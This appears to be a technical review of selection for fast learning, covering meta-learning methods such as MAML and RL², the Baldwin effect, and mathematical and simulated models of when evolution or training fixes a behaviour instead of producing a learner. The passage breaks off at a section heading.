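# Selecting for fast learning: when meta-learning and evolution fix a behaviour instead of a general ability to learn

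## What it means to select for fast learning

A slow process selects for fast learning whenever it favours systems that perform well after a short period of learning. Biological evolution does this when animals that learn quickly leave more offspring. Machine-learning researchers do it deliberately in meta-learning, or learning to learn, by training a system on many tasks so that it will need little data for the next one. Developers do something similar when they keep whichever version of an AI system learns new tasks fastest.

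All these cases have two nested processes. The outer loop, which can be evolution, training across tasks, or a developer's choices, slowly determines what a system starts with. In the faster inner loop, one system learns one task from that starting point. The system's lifetime is the steps, trials or examples it gets on that task.

An animal finding its way around a new place illustrates both loops, evolution and learning from experience. Some of its neurons, called place cells, tend to fire only when it stands in a particular spot. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, points out that the tendency to form place cells is innate, but the animal has to learn what they represent in each environment.

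The machine case comes from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017). Each task was a sine wave with its own amplitude (between 0.1 and 5.0) and phase, or sideways shift (between 0 and π). A small neural network was given ten points from one wave and had to predict the rest. The inner loop adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, once in response to those ten points. The outer loop used many waves to tune the weights from which every adjustment started.

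### The general objective

Both cases fit one formula. Let *s* be the starting state that the outer loop controls. The outer loop looks for

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\left[\mathcal{L}_T\big(U_T^{N}(s)\big)\right]$$

where *p(T)* is the distribution that supplies the tasks, $U_T^{N}(s)$ is the state that the system reaches after *N* inner-loop steps on task *T*, and $\mathcal{L}_T$ is the loss, a measure of error on that task. In words: choose the start that gives the lowest average error after *N* steps of learning. The evolutionary algorithm of Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, follows this recipe closely. It gives each individual several tasks, lets it take *N* learning steps on each from the same inherited state, adds up the scores and breeds from the best.

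When *N* = 0, the formula rewards only innate performance, meaning how well the system does before any learning. When *N* is very large, a decent learner reaches a good solution from almost any starting state, so selection has little effect on that state. Fernando and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which Keesing and Stork evolved the initial weights of networks that classified digits and found that too much learning per lifetime left too little selection on those weights.

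Some outer loops add up the score over the whole lifetime instead of measuring it only at the end. Mistakes made while learning then lower the total, and the loss relative to a system that knows what to do from the start is called the "cost of learning". An outer loop can also favour fast learners without scoring speed. *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021) describes simulated creatures whose bodies evolved in ways that made learning faster, although there was no explicit selection for speed.

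The starting state can include several kinds of thing:

- The initial weights of a network.
- The learning rule, which is the formula that turns experience into changes of the weights.
- Hyperparameters, which are settings of the learning rule such as the learning rate (the size of each change). Fernando and colleagues also evolved a mask that marked which weights could change at all.
- An inherited reward. Turney, Whitley and Anderson, in *Evolution, Learning, and Instinct*, describe simulations by Batali and Grundy in which networks evolved their own "motivation system", the internal equivalent of pleasure and pain that drives learning.
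- Program code around a model, for example the instructions, tools and memory that a developer builds around a language model whose weights stay fixed.

Any of them can contain a head start that is easy to miss. An animal that inherits a taste for the right food still has to learn where to find it, but it has much less to learn than one that must also learn what to eat.

### MAML and RL²

Two methods from 2016 and 2017 became the standard machine forms. The one behind the sine-wave example is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, and its outer loop sets only the initial weights, written θ. For a task $T_i$, the inner loop takes one step (or a few) of gradient descent, which shifts every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

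$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{T_i}(f_\theta)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights θ, and α is the learning rate. The outer loop then minimises the error that remains after the step, over many tasks:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{T_i \sim p(T)} \mathcal{L}_{T_i}(f_{\theta_i'})$$

The sum contains the adapted weights $\theta_i'$, but the outer loop adjusts θ. It also measures the remaining error on fresh examples from the same task, so a network can't reduce that error by fitting only the examples it has just seen. Calculating the outer gradient exactly requires second derivatives, because it involves differentiating through the inner gradient. Finn and colleagues found that dropping those terms barely reduced accuracy. On MiniImagenet, a benchmark in which a network must tell apart five unfamiliar kinds of object after one picture of each, accuracy was 48.1% without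 them and 48.7% with them.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name, in which an agent stores what it learns about a new task in the activity of a recurrent network. RL stands for reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, and the name refers to one reinforcement-learning process that produces another. A recurrent network carries its activity from each time step to the next. At every step, the agent receives the current observation, its last action and the reward that followed. During training, an outer algorithm slowly changes the network's weights across many tasks to raise the total reward over several episodes of each task. The activity carries over between episodes of the same task, and the experimenters reset it when a new task begins. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activity changes as the agent learns. *Meta-Learning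 and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, divides RL² into an outer and an inner stage, although a single network contains both.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several levers with unknown chances of paying out. With five levers and ten pulls, random choice earned 5.0 on average, the Gittins index, a method that human theorists designed for such problems, earned 6.6, and RL² earned 6.7. No lever is better than another in advance, so everything above 5.0 came from learning within the task. With fifty levers and 500 pulls, RL² earned only 438.9, while the Gittins index earned 463.7. The outer loop had failed to find a better learner that the network could implement, because the same architecture matched the Gittins index when the experimenters trained it to copy that method's choices.

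### The Baldwin effect

The idea that selection for learning can end in instinct is much older than these methods. In *A New Factor in Evolution*, the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin (1896) tried to explain how useful habits could become instincts in later generations even though no animal inherits what its parents learned. He imagined creatures that hold objects with the thumb and fingers on the same side. Under pressure, some discover how to press the thumb against the fingers from the opposite side. If the young without this grip die, the survivors are those plastic enough to learn it (plasticity is the capacity to change behaviour through experience). Each generation learns the grip again, which keeps the species alive until enough inborn variations have accumulated to make the grip instinctive. Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn proposed similar ideas in the same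 year. Baldwin called the process organic selection, and George Gaylord Simpson renamed it the Baldwin effect in 1953.

The biologist John Maynard Smith set out the argument in its usual two phases in *When learning guides evolution* (1987). First, if individuals differ genetically in their capacity to learn, the best learners leave the most descendants and the genes behind that capacity spread. Then, if the environment and the best thing to learn stay the same, genes can come to determine a trait that individuals previously had to acquire "afresh in each generation". Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) brought the idea to computer scientists with a simulation in which learning sped up evolution.

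The second phase is called genetic assimilation, a term from Conrad Waddington, who produced such a change in flies. Turney and colleagues explain that learning takes time and energy and sometimes involves dangerous mistakes, so an animal born with the behaviour outcompetes one that must learn it. Without these disadvantages, assimilation stops as soon as every individual reliably learns the behaviour. Assimilation also requires a genome that produces the behaviour without learning and that mutation has a reasonable chance of reaching. The sine waves don't meet this requirement because no single set of weights fits them all.

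Biologists disagree about the vocabulary and about how often this happens. In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) prefer the wider term genetic accommodation for the second phase and object to equating assimilation with the Baldwin effect. They also saw no clear empirical evidence for the effect at the time. Baldwin himself did not think that evolution always ended in instinct. He quoted Preyer's remark that the more coordinated movements an animal is born with, the fewer it can learn afterwards, and he argued that in humans the inherited instincts had broken up to make room for learning.

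Lamarckian inheritance can also turn a habit in one generation into an instinct in a later one, because parents pass on what they learned. In Baldwinian evolution, offspring inherit the state their parents started from, changed only by mutation and the mixing of genes, and have to learn everything again, so learning affects evolution only by influencing which parents reproduce. MAML resembles Baldwinian evolution in that it discards the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ after each task and keeps θ, but its outer gradient carries information about how to improve θ that natural selection lacks.

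Fernando and colleagues compared Lamarckian and Baldwinian inheritance in a simulated running cheetah. The Lamarckian animals kept their learned weights from one task to the next and passed them to their offspring, while the Baldwinian animals returned to their inherited weights before each task. When the target speed rose slightly with each task, the Lamarckian animals did better because the solution to one task was a good starting point for the next. When the tasks alternated between running forwards and backwards, the Lamarckian animals got stuck running backwards, while the Baldwinian animals learned both. The second comparison used five evolutionary runs, so it is more a clear illustration than a measurement.

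### Telling a good learner from a head start

The objective depends only on performance after learning. A system can reach a low error because its learning process is good or because it began close to the answer, and the outer loop rewards both equally. People who breed animals for learning have the same difficulty. Wahlsten (1972), in *Genetic Experiments with Animal Learning*, concluded from the breeding work of his day that general learning ability and task-specific abilities both matter, and that for most tasks nobody knew their relative importance.

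Three measurements help to separate the two. They are innate performance, the learning curve on the training tasks (those that the outer loop used for selection), and the learning curve on held-out tasks, which the experimenter has kept out of selection. A learning curve plots performance against the amount of experience. One would expect roughly these patterns, where the target behaviour is the behaviour that solves the training tasks:

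| What the outer loop has produced | Innate performance on training tasks | Curve on training tasks | Curve on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target behaviour, built in | High | High from the start, nearly flat | Low, slow to rise |
| Prior knowledge of one family of tasks | Low to middling | Steep | Steep within the family, slow outside it |
| A general ability to learn | Low | Rises | Rises on unfamiliar tasks too |

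For some tasks, we can calculate the best performance possible without learning. On the sine-wave tasks, a network that cannot learn would do best by producing the average of all the waves. Over the ranges that Finn and colleagues used, that average is a sine-shaped curve with an amplitude of about 1.6 and a mean squared error of about 3.0. A network can achieve a lower average error only by using information from the task's own data. The network evolved by Fernando and colleagues produced a sine wave before it had seen a single point, but even a population without any learning would be expected to evolve that shape. The evidence for learning is that a few gradient steps then moved the curve towards the particular wave of that lifetime, and did so faster than in a network that had gone through ordinary pretraining.

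A learner with poor innate performance can still have a head start. Finn and colleagues trained simulated robots to run forwards or backwards, and the robots adapted after a single gradient step. No robot can know which direction will be rewarded before it gets feedback, so its innate score has to be mediocre. But the initial weights could already contain nearly everything difficult about the task, above all how to run, so that the gradient step only has to settle the direction. There are also only two tasks, so neither can be held out for testing.

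The learning curve on training tasks shows whether experience makes any difference. If the curve is high and flat, the system may have stored the solutions and be ignoring the current task's data, a failure that meta-learning researchers call memorisation. A steep curve is harder to interpret, as the robots show, so held-out tasks are needed. MiniImagenet has 64 classes of object for training and 24 others for testing. On those new classes, MAML reached 48.7% after one picture of each, against 28.9% for a network trained in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned, and 20% for guessing. This is good evidence of a learning advantage that carries over to new objects, but the test used the same kind of task as training. General learning ability also includes how quickly and how well a system learns other held-out tasks, above all those unlike the ones it was selected on.

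### Useful priors

Most systems that people would call good fast learners fall somewhere between a fixed answer and a general learner. They have a prior, or a set of built-in expectations about the tasks to come, and need data to settle the rest. Turney and colleagues describe this range in terms of bias, by which they mean anything in a learner, apart from its data, that makes it prefer one result over another. Every learner has some bias. Turney associates strong bias with instinct and weak bias with learning, and on that account the Baldwin effect is a gradual shift from weak to strong bias. *Neuro-evolutionary Frameworks for Generalized Learning Agents* (2020) makes the same point with predators and prey, where selection favours ever shorter learning times until the behaviour is in effect an instinct. There is no obvious point at which learning stops and instinct begins.

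Designers often want a prior in the middle of this range. When all the points that MAML received lay in one half of the inputs, the network could still infer the amplitude and phase in the other half, because it had built-in knowledge that the curve was periodic. It still needed the points to identify the particular wave. Reinforcement learning systems of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of continuous play to master an Atari game that a human player mastered in two hours, a difference that Duan and colleagues attributed largely to the lack of a good prior. They designed RL² with this kind of knowledge in mind, and they treat the distribution of training tasks as the prior to be built into the agent.

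Monkeys can acquire such a prior within one lifetime. In an early experiment that Wang describes, they saw two new objects every six trials, and only one brought a reward. After long practice with many pairs, the monkeys learned to use the outcome of their first choice, which had to be a guess, to make the other five. They had learned a rule rather than a stored answer, since it works for objects they have never seen, but it would fail if the reward switched objects halfway through the six trials.

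## Mathematical models of when a fixed behaviour beats learning

Two numbers are enough to build a case in which selection cannot tell a good learner from a head start. Suppose that each task has a target *c*, and that a system with the value θ has the loss ½(θ − *c*)². The inner loop is one step of gradient descent with learning rate α. The gradient is θ − *c*, so the step moves the system to θ − α(θ − *c*), and the remaining loss is

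$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2(\theta-c)^2$$

The outer loop chooses both θ and α, and it scores only this remaining loss.

If every training task has *c* = 3, a system with θ = 3 and α = 0 has the answer stored and never changes. A system with θ = 0 and α = 1 starts with the wrong answer and reaches the right one in one step. Both finish with a loss of zero, so selection favours neither. On a held-out task with *c* = 7, the system with the stored answer finishes with a loss of 8 and the learner with a loss of 0.

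These two systems are only the extremes. The training loss is zero whenever θ = 3 or α = 1. A system with both values starts with the right answer and would still learn *c* = 7 in one step. A system can therefore store the answer and still be able to learn, but selection on identical tasks doesn't favour keeping that ability.

Once the targets vary, the tie disappears. If they have mean *m* and variance *v*, the average loss is

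$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2\left[v+(\theta-m)^2\right]$$

If *c* varies between tasks, only α = 1 brings the loss to zero. With two equally likely tasks, *c* = 2 and *c* = 4, the best fixed value is 3, which leaves a loss of ½ on each, while the learner's loss is still zero. But the advantage of learning shrinks as the variance falls. At *v* = 0.01, the fixed system loses only 0.005 per task, and a small disadvantage of learning would outweigh that.

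Noise is one such disadvantage. Suppose that the learner sees the target with a random error of variance *s*². The average loss becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\alpha)^2\big(v+(\theta-m)^2\big)+\alpha^2 s^2\right]$$

and the best settings are θ = *m* and α = *v*/(*v* + *s*²). If all tasks are the same, the best α is now 0, because a system that reacts to the data only picks up errors. If the tasks vary as much as the noise does, the best α is ½. Learning comes in gradually as the tasks become more varied. It does so because the data cost nothing here: the learner gets its look at the target whether or not it uses it. Animals and reinforcement-learning agents usually have to give something up to find out what they don't know.

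### When finding out costs something

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied a simple problem in which learning can reduce an agent's reward. The agent has a lifetime of *T* pulls on two levers. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0, and the risky lever gives μ on average. μ stays constant during a lifetime but is drawn anew for each one from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σp. The risky lever is therefore usually worse, but a larger σp makes tasks differ more. Individual rewards from the risky lever vary around μ with standard deviation σl. A larger σl means that the agent needs more pulls to estimate μ, and Lange and Sprekeler use σl as a stand-in for task complexity.

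They assume that the agent pulls the risky lever *n* times, forms an estimate $\hat\mu$ from its prior knowledge and the payouts, and then stays with whichever lever looks better. The best number of exploratory pulls is

$$n^{*}=\arg\max_{n}\Big[-n+(T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu\,p(\hat{\mu}>0)\big]\Big]$$

Each exploratory pull yields an average reward of −1, which gives the term −*n*. The other term is the number of pulls left multiplied by the agent's expected reward per pull. In lifetimes where its estimate is positive, the agent earns μ per pull. In the others, it returns to the safe lever and earns nothing.

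Without noise (σl = 0), a single pull reveals μ exactly. Knowing μ is then worth the average of μ over the cases where it is positive, with zero for the rest:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu,0)]=\sigma_p\,\varphi(1/\sigma_p)-\Phi(-1/\sigma_p)$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. Some values show how fast this grows with the variety of the tasks:

| σp | Lifetimes in which the risky lever is better | Value of knowing μ, per later pull | Shortest lifetime in which exploring pays |
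|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 237 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.083 | 14 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 0.40 | 4 |

At σp = 0.5, an agent that tries the risky lever loses 1 on average and gains an average of 0.0042 on each later pull, so exploring is worthwhile only in lifetimes of more than about 236 pulls. In a lifetime of 100 pulls, the best policy is never to try the risky lever, even though about one agent in 44 will then use the worse lever all its life. At σp = 2, exploring is worthwhile even in very short lifetimes.

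Noise moves the border. After *n* noisy pulls, the agent's estimates vary across lifetimes with variance

$$s_n^2=\frac{n\sigma_p^4}{n\sigma_p^2+\sigma_l^2}$$

and the value of exploring follows if $s_n$ takes the place of σp in the expression above. Take σp = 1 and σl = 2. Without noise, exploring would pay from 14 pulls. With this noise it doesn't pay in any lifetime up to 163 pulls. From 164 the best plan is to explore four times, and in a lifetime of 1,000 it is to explore about 17 times.

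The best number of exploratory pulls jumps from zero to four. In a lifetime of 170, an agent that makes one exploratory pull ends up 0.67 worse off on average than an agent that never explores. Two pulls leave it 0.36 worse off, three roughly break even, and four leave it 0.17 better off. A little exploration sacrifices nearly as much reward as it would in a noiseless world, but provides too little information to change the agent's later choices. An outer loop that improves a non-exploring agent by small steps would therefore have to pass through worse agents before reaching better ones.

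A fixed behaviour can therefore be best for two different reasons. The tasks may be so alike that there is hardly anything to learn, or they may differ enough that adapting would be very useful, but learning what to do takes too much of the lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler stress the second reason because the usual view in biology is that evolution hard-codes what is the same for every member of a species. On their account, evolution should also hard-code rough answers to some questions whose true answers vary between individuals.

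The model assumes that the outer loop has matched the agent perfectly to *T*, σp and σl, and that μ never changes during the agent's life, both of which help the agent. But it also requires the agent to fix the number of exploratory pulls in advance. An agent that could stop exploring after one terrible payout would do at least as well, so the region in which learning beats a fixed behaviour must be at least as large as the formula suggests.

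### Networks that learn not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler then checked whether meta-learning would find these policies without being given the formula. They trained RL² agents, the recurrent networks that learn within a lifetime through their activity alone, on bandits with many combinations of σp and σl and several lifetime lengths. Each network also received a time signal. To measure exploration, they tested the trained agents on bandits in which the risky lever always had a mean reward of −1 and counted how often the agents pulled it.

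As the theory predicts, the trained agents fell into two regimes, and the border between them shifted with the length of the lifetime. In the learning regime, the network's internal activity settled into one of two states, depending on which lever was better. In the other regime, it settled into a single state, and the agent chose the safe lever even in lifetimes when the risky one was better. The architecture and training method were the same in both regimes, so the set of tasks and the time available for each determined whether the outer loop produced a learner.

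Near the border, chance also affected which strategy a network adopted. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting conditions, on tasks for which the theory narrowly favours learning. Some never pulled the risky lever, and the rest explored by varying amounts. Further from the border, on either side, all 1,000 networks adopted a similar strategy. One would expect this pattern if the two strategies are separate peaks with worse policies between them, as in the example with 170 pulls. An average over training runs can mislead when networks split this way, because a mean of two exploratory pulls might come from some networks that make none and others that make four or more.

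In their work on memorisation in meta-learning, Yin and colleagues (2019) treated ignoring the current task's data as a fault in a meta-learner. In the bandit, ignoring that data is the best policy for a wide range of task distributions. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wanted the system for. A developer who wants a general learner may have chosen a task distribution that rewards a fixed behaviour instead.

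Lange and Sprekeler tested whether this holds in a richer problem, a maze on a 6 × 6 grid with three rewards. The smallest reward was in the same place in every lifetime. The middle one could be in any of 5 places and the largest in any of 11 places along the far edges, and neither moved during a lifetime. The agent couldn't see the rewards. When it reached one, it collected the payoff and returned to its starting corner, so it could go back to a good reward repeatedly once it had found one.

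Agents trained with short lifetimes walked straight to the small reward every time. Agents with longer lifetimes first searched the places where the middle reward could be, and those with even longer lifetimes searched for the largest. Once an agent had found the largest reward, it took a shorter route there than it had while searching. Near the end of its life, when it no longer had time to get that far, it switched to the small reward close by. So the adaptive agents had also inherited fixed knowledge of where the small reward was, and used it when that was the best reward they could still reach.

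These strategies transferred poorly to other lifetimes. Agents earned less reward per step the more their test lifetime differed from their training lifetime, whether it was longer or shorter. An agent trained with a 10-step lifetime and then given 100 steps kept going to the small reward, although it had plenty of time to find a better one. Testing on held-out mazes with the training lifetime would not have exposed this, because the agent would have done very well. An experimenter has to vary the lifetime as well as the task to discover that the agent cannot use extra experience.

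Engineers who want robots to adapt quickly can run into the same problem. Lange and Sprekeler point out that a robot that adapts slowly may damage itself, which is a good reason to optimise its controller for a short adaptation period. But a short period favours controllers that explore too little to find the best policy, or that don't learn at all.

### Predictability within a lifetime and between generations

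Biologists had asked when learning is advantageous long before anyone trained such networks. David Stephens gave the best-known answer in 1991, with a model that separates change between generations from change within a lifetime. Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, summarise his conclusion that learning is advantageous when events differ between generations but are regular within one. If nothing changes between generations, evolution can fix the right behaviour, and if events are irregular within a lifetime, what an animal has learned doesn't help it predict what will happen next.

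The amount of change alone doesn't determine whether learning beats a fixed behaviour. Suppose an animal chooses between two foods, and food A is the right choice 80% of the time. An animal with a fixed taste for A is right 80% of the time. A simple learner starts with A and then picks whichever food was right at the previous meal. If the right food stays the same for a whole lifetime of ten meals, and is A in 80% of lifetimes, the learner is right on 80% of first meals and all later ones, which makes 98% overall. If the right food is instead drawn at random for each meal, with the same 80% chance of A, the learner is right after the first meal only when two successive meals match, which happens 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). It then does worse than the animal with the fixed taste, although A is right equally often in both cases.

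Even in the second world, a learner that kept a long record of outcomes would discover that A is usually right and would end up behaving like the fixed animal. It would still have no advantage over an animal born preferring A.

In terms of Stephens's two kinds of predictability, Lange and Sprekeler's bandit is perfectly regular within a lifetime, and σp sets how much it changes between lifetimes. Their model adds lifetime length and task difficulty. They suspect that if μ drifted during a lifetime, the time it stayed roughly constant would play much the same role as lifetime length does now, but they didn't test this.

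The theory is harder to apply to real animals. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report a consensus that the predictability and time scale of change are crucial, but warn that modellers mean markedly different things by "change". Comparing species also requires assumptions about past environments that nobody can observe. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, avoided this problem by evolving fruit flies in environments they controlled.

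More detailed models don't always give a smooth relation between change and learning either. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, small networks evolve together with a simple, biologically inspired learning rule. Where learning evolved, the size and frequency of environmental change did not affect the learning rate or the number of learning episodes per individual. At least in this model, environmental change may have more influence on whether learning evolves than on how much learning an animal does.

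Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, agree with Stephens that learning evolves only if events are predictable within a lifetime, but they argue that it can evolve without any change between generations. Most earlier models, including Stephens's, compared a learner with an animal that had only one inherited action. Real animals that don't learn can still inherit many responses, such as fleeing from one thing and eating another. Dridi and Lehmann conclude that learning beats such a repertoire when the repertoire is too large for the animal to inherit.

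Their animal has room for *m* associations between a stimulus and an action. It inherits *g* of them, and the remaining *m* − *g* places form a short-term memory. The environment contains $N_s$ stimuli, all equally common in the long run, and the animal meets them in blocks, so that for a while it deals with only a few. Its average payoff is

$$f(g)=P_I\,\pi_C+(1-P_I)\big[P_L\,\pi_L+(1-P_L)\,\pi_U\big]$$

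Here $P_I = g/N_s$ is the chance that the animal has an inherited response to the current stimulus, and $P_L$ is the chance that a stimulus with no inherited response is in the animal's short-term memory. The payoffs for an inherited, a learned and a random response are $\pi_C$, $\pi_L$ and $\pi_U$, with $\pi_C > \pi_L > \pi_U$.

In an invented example, an animal has ten places and meets stimuli in blocks of ten that rarely change. The payoff is 1 for an inherited response, 0.9 for a learned one and 0 for a stimulus it doesn't recognise. If the world contains only ten stimuli, an animal that inherits all ten responses earns the full payoff of 1. If the world contains 1,000 stimuli, the same animal is prepared for 1% of them and earns 0.01. An animal with ten short-term places forgets a stimulus that it hasn't met in the last ten steps, so it recognises about 65% of what it meets (1 − 0.9¹⁰)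 and earns about 0.59 in either world. Learning therefore does much better in the larger world, even though every generation faces the same 1,000 stimuli.

Dridi and Lehmann make some assumptions that disadvantage learning. Inherited responses are always correct, and the animal has no long-term memory. Other assumptions favour learning. They assume that the animal gains more from a remembered stimulus than from an unfamiliar one, without modelling how it learns the right action. They also treat each inherited response as separate, so the responses cannot share a general rule. If one inherited rule, such as "avoid anything large that moves fast", covered hundreds of stimuli, a small genome could encode responses to many more of them.

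### The cost of learning

In the first example, the outer loop scored only the result of learning, and the stored answer tied with the one-step learner. In *No Pain, No Gain*, Mayley (1996) examined what happens when learning takes energy and time and risks mistakes, from eating a bad-tasting berry to falling down a precipice. He asked whether these drawbacks are enough to turn a learned behaviour into an inherited one.

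Let an individual with the inherited behaviour *I* learn the behaviour *J*. If some genome could produce *J* without learning, the learner's fitness is

$$F=f(J)-C(I,J)$$

where *f(J)* is the fitness of an individual born with *J*, and *C(I, J)* is the cost of getting from one behaviour to the other. Once the whole population can learn *J*, everyone shares the first term, and selection acts only on the cost. Individuals born closer to *J* have less to learn and pay less. Generation by generation, the population moves towards being born with *J*.

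Whether such drawbacks of learning affect fitness depends on the scoring. In Mayley's terms, assessment is "posthumous" if the outer loop scores only the result of learning, as in MAML, and "continual" if it adds up performance from birth, as in RL². Mayley notes that Hinton and Nowlan's simulation penalizes learning even though it appears to use posthumous assessment, because its fitness function subtracts points for every trial an individual needs.

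Mayley tested the effect of a penalty for learning in a population of 100 individuals, each with a genome of 20 bits. In the basic version, the behaviour was a copy of the genome, and fitness was the number of 1s in the behaviour. An individual learned by trying every change of a single bit and keeping the best, so learning could raise its fitness by at most one point. In the version with a penalty, an individual that improved its fitness this way lost half a point. Mayley ran each version 20 times for 100 generations.

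When learning carried no penalty, the population reached the best behaviour sooner than it did without learning, but only about 15% of individuals had it from birth. Mayley calculated that random mutation alone would produce roughly 18%, so selection had done nothing to make the last bit innate. When learning carried a penalty, about 90% had the behaviour from birth, and the remaining 10% were mostly new mutants whose parents had all 20 bits right.

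The genome also came to encode the answer because learning could correct only one bit. An individual therefore needed at least 19 of the 20 bits correct at birth to reach the top score, even in the population with no penalty for learning. When the inner loop can change very little, the outer loop must supply nearly all of the solution, however the system is scored. The finished system still appears to learn the task in a single step.

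Mayley's simulation is also weaker evidence for the loss of learning than the figure of 90% suggests, because it penalised individuals only when they used learning, and all of them kept the ability to flip a bit. The equivalent in the quadratic example is to count the loss both before and after the gradient step. With *c* = 3, a learner that starts at θ = 0 then incurs a loss of 4.5 on its first attempt, which favours θ = 3. But the system with θ = 3 and α = 1 does exactly as well as the one with θ = 3 and α = 0, so penalising mistakes favours a better starting point without removing the ability to learn. Selection removes that ability only if the ability itself lowers fitness, either because the learning mechanism uses resources such as energy or because it does harm by reacting to noise.

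A fitness penalty for learning also fails to replace learning with a fixed behaviour if evolution can't reach the right genome. Mayley showed this with a second version of his model, in which the behaviour was a copy of the genome if the genome had an even number of 1s, and its exact opposite if the number was odd. Two behaviours that differed in one bit therefore came from genomes that differed in 19 bits, but each mutation changed at most one bit. The populations failed to reach the best behaviour with or without learning, and nearly all individuals kept learning despite the penalty. Mayley calls the missing property neighbourhood correlation, which means that behaviours a few learning steps apart must also have genomes a few mutations apart.

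This version is deliberately extreme, and Mayley says that the usual genetic operators, which can change several bits and recombine two parents, would loosen the restriction. His paper also illustrates the principle with language. It is hard to imagine a genome that specifies English at birth, even if English were universal and never changed, so evolution does better to supply a tendency to acquire language and leave the details to learning.

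### How learning can hide inherited differences

Learning can also slow the evolution of an inherited answer by making good and bad starting points perform alike. In the quadratic example with α = 1, systems that start at 0, 3 and 100 all end with no loss, so scoring the end result in the outer loop provides no information about θ. Mayley named this the hiding effect in *Guiding or Hiding* (1997).

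Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, worked out when learning hides inherited differences and when it magnifies them. Let *f(x)* be the fitness of genotype *x* without learning and $f_l(x)$ its fitness with learning, both positive and rising with *x*. What matters for selection is the relative difference between individuals, so the strength of selection is the slope of fitness divided by fitness. Comparing this quantity with and without learning leads to the ratio

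$$g(x)=\frac{f_l(x)}{f(x)}$$

which they call the gain function. If *g* rises with *x*, innately better individuals gain proportionally more from learning, and evolution speeds up. If *g* falls, evolution slows down.

An animal with an inherited fitness of 2 leaves twice as many offspring as one with a fitness of 1. If learning adds 8 to both, their fitnesses become 10 and 9, and the advantage shrinks from 100% to 11%. Even learning that benefits everyone by the same amount therefore weakens selection against poor starting points. If learning triples both fitnesses, the relative advantage stays the same. If it raises them to 8 and 2, the better animal leaves four times as many offspring as the other.

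The timing of learning matters when the score covers the whole lifetime. In simulations by Paenke and colleagues where all genotypes had the same shape of learning curve, early learning had a stronger effect than late learning, whether it sped evolution up or slowed it down. An animal that learns early spends most of its life at its final level, so its score is close to one based on that level alone. An animal that learns late spends most of its life showing what it inherited. Differences in curve shape between genotypes can also affect selection, even when the end results of learning do not. Paenke and colleagues had learning triple everyone's final fitness, which on its own has no effect on selection. Evolution still sped up when innately strong individuals learned early and weak ones late, and it slowed down when weak individuals learned early and strong ones late.

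The analysis treats the genotype as a single number and takes the ability to learn as given, so it covers how fast an inherited starting point improves but not whether evolution will preserve the ability to learn. It still helps to explain why learning has sped up evolution in some simulations and slowed it in others. Keesing and Stork, in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, found both effects in one system. Evolution was slow with no learning or too much, and fastest with an amount in between.

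## Simulated evolution with one unchanging task

When every generation faces the same task, an answer stored in the genome stays correct. Mayley's models suggest that selection will favour a genome that stores the answer if learning lowers fitness and mutation can produce such a genome. Simulations show how often populations evolve one, and how their ability to learn changes as they evolve.

### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

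Hinton and Nowlan chose a task that gives evolution no clues. An organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the million or so ways of setting them (2²⁰) is of any use. A network with 19 correct settings is no better than one with none, so evolution without learning has to hit on all 20 at once. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to finding a needle in a haystack. Their simulation works as follows:

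1. One gene controls each connection. It has three possible forms, or alleles: 1 sets the connection correctly from birth, 0 sets it wrongly, and ? leaves it open for learning.
2. The starting population has 1,000 individuals with random genes. On average a quarter of the alleles are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are ?.
3. Each individual guesses random settings for its ? connections, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it finds the correct network. An individual with even one 0 can never succeed.
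4. An individual that succeeds on guess *g* has a fitness of 1 + 19(1 − *g*/1000). One born with the correct network scores 20, and one that never finds it scores 1.
5. Individuals become parents with a probability proportional to their fitness. Each child takes the first part of its genome from one parent and the rest from the other. It inherits the ? alleles but not the settings that its parents found for them, and there is no mutation.

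In a typical starting population, only about three of the 1,000 individuals carry no 0. These individuals have 13 plastic (?) alleles on average, which leaves roughly 8,000 combinations to try. Fewer than one in five of these individuals finds the right combination in time, so the first generation often has no successful learner. Once one appears, it usually has many more offspring than the rest, and the 0s soon die out. According to *How to Shift Bias*, average fitness was about 11.6 after 50 generations, whereas a population without learning would be expected to stay at about 1.

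Learning helps here because it rewards genomes that are only partly right. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the simulation, describes learning as giving value to a subset of the required genes that would otherwise be useless. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

The organisms also start with an ability that the 20 genes don't encode. They stop guessing when they find the correct network, so they must be able to recognise it. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge in a footnote that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin.

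### Why assimilation stalls

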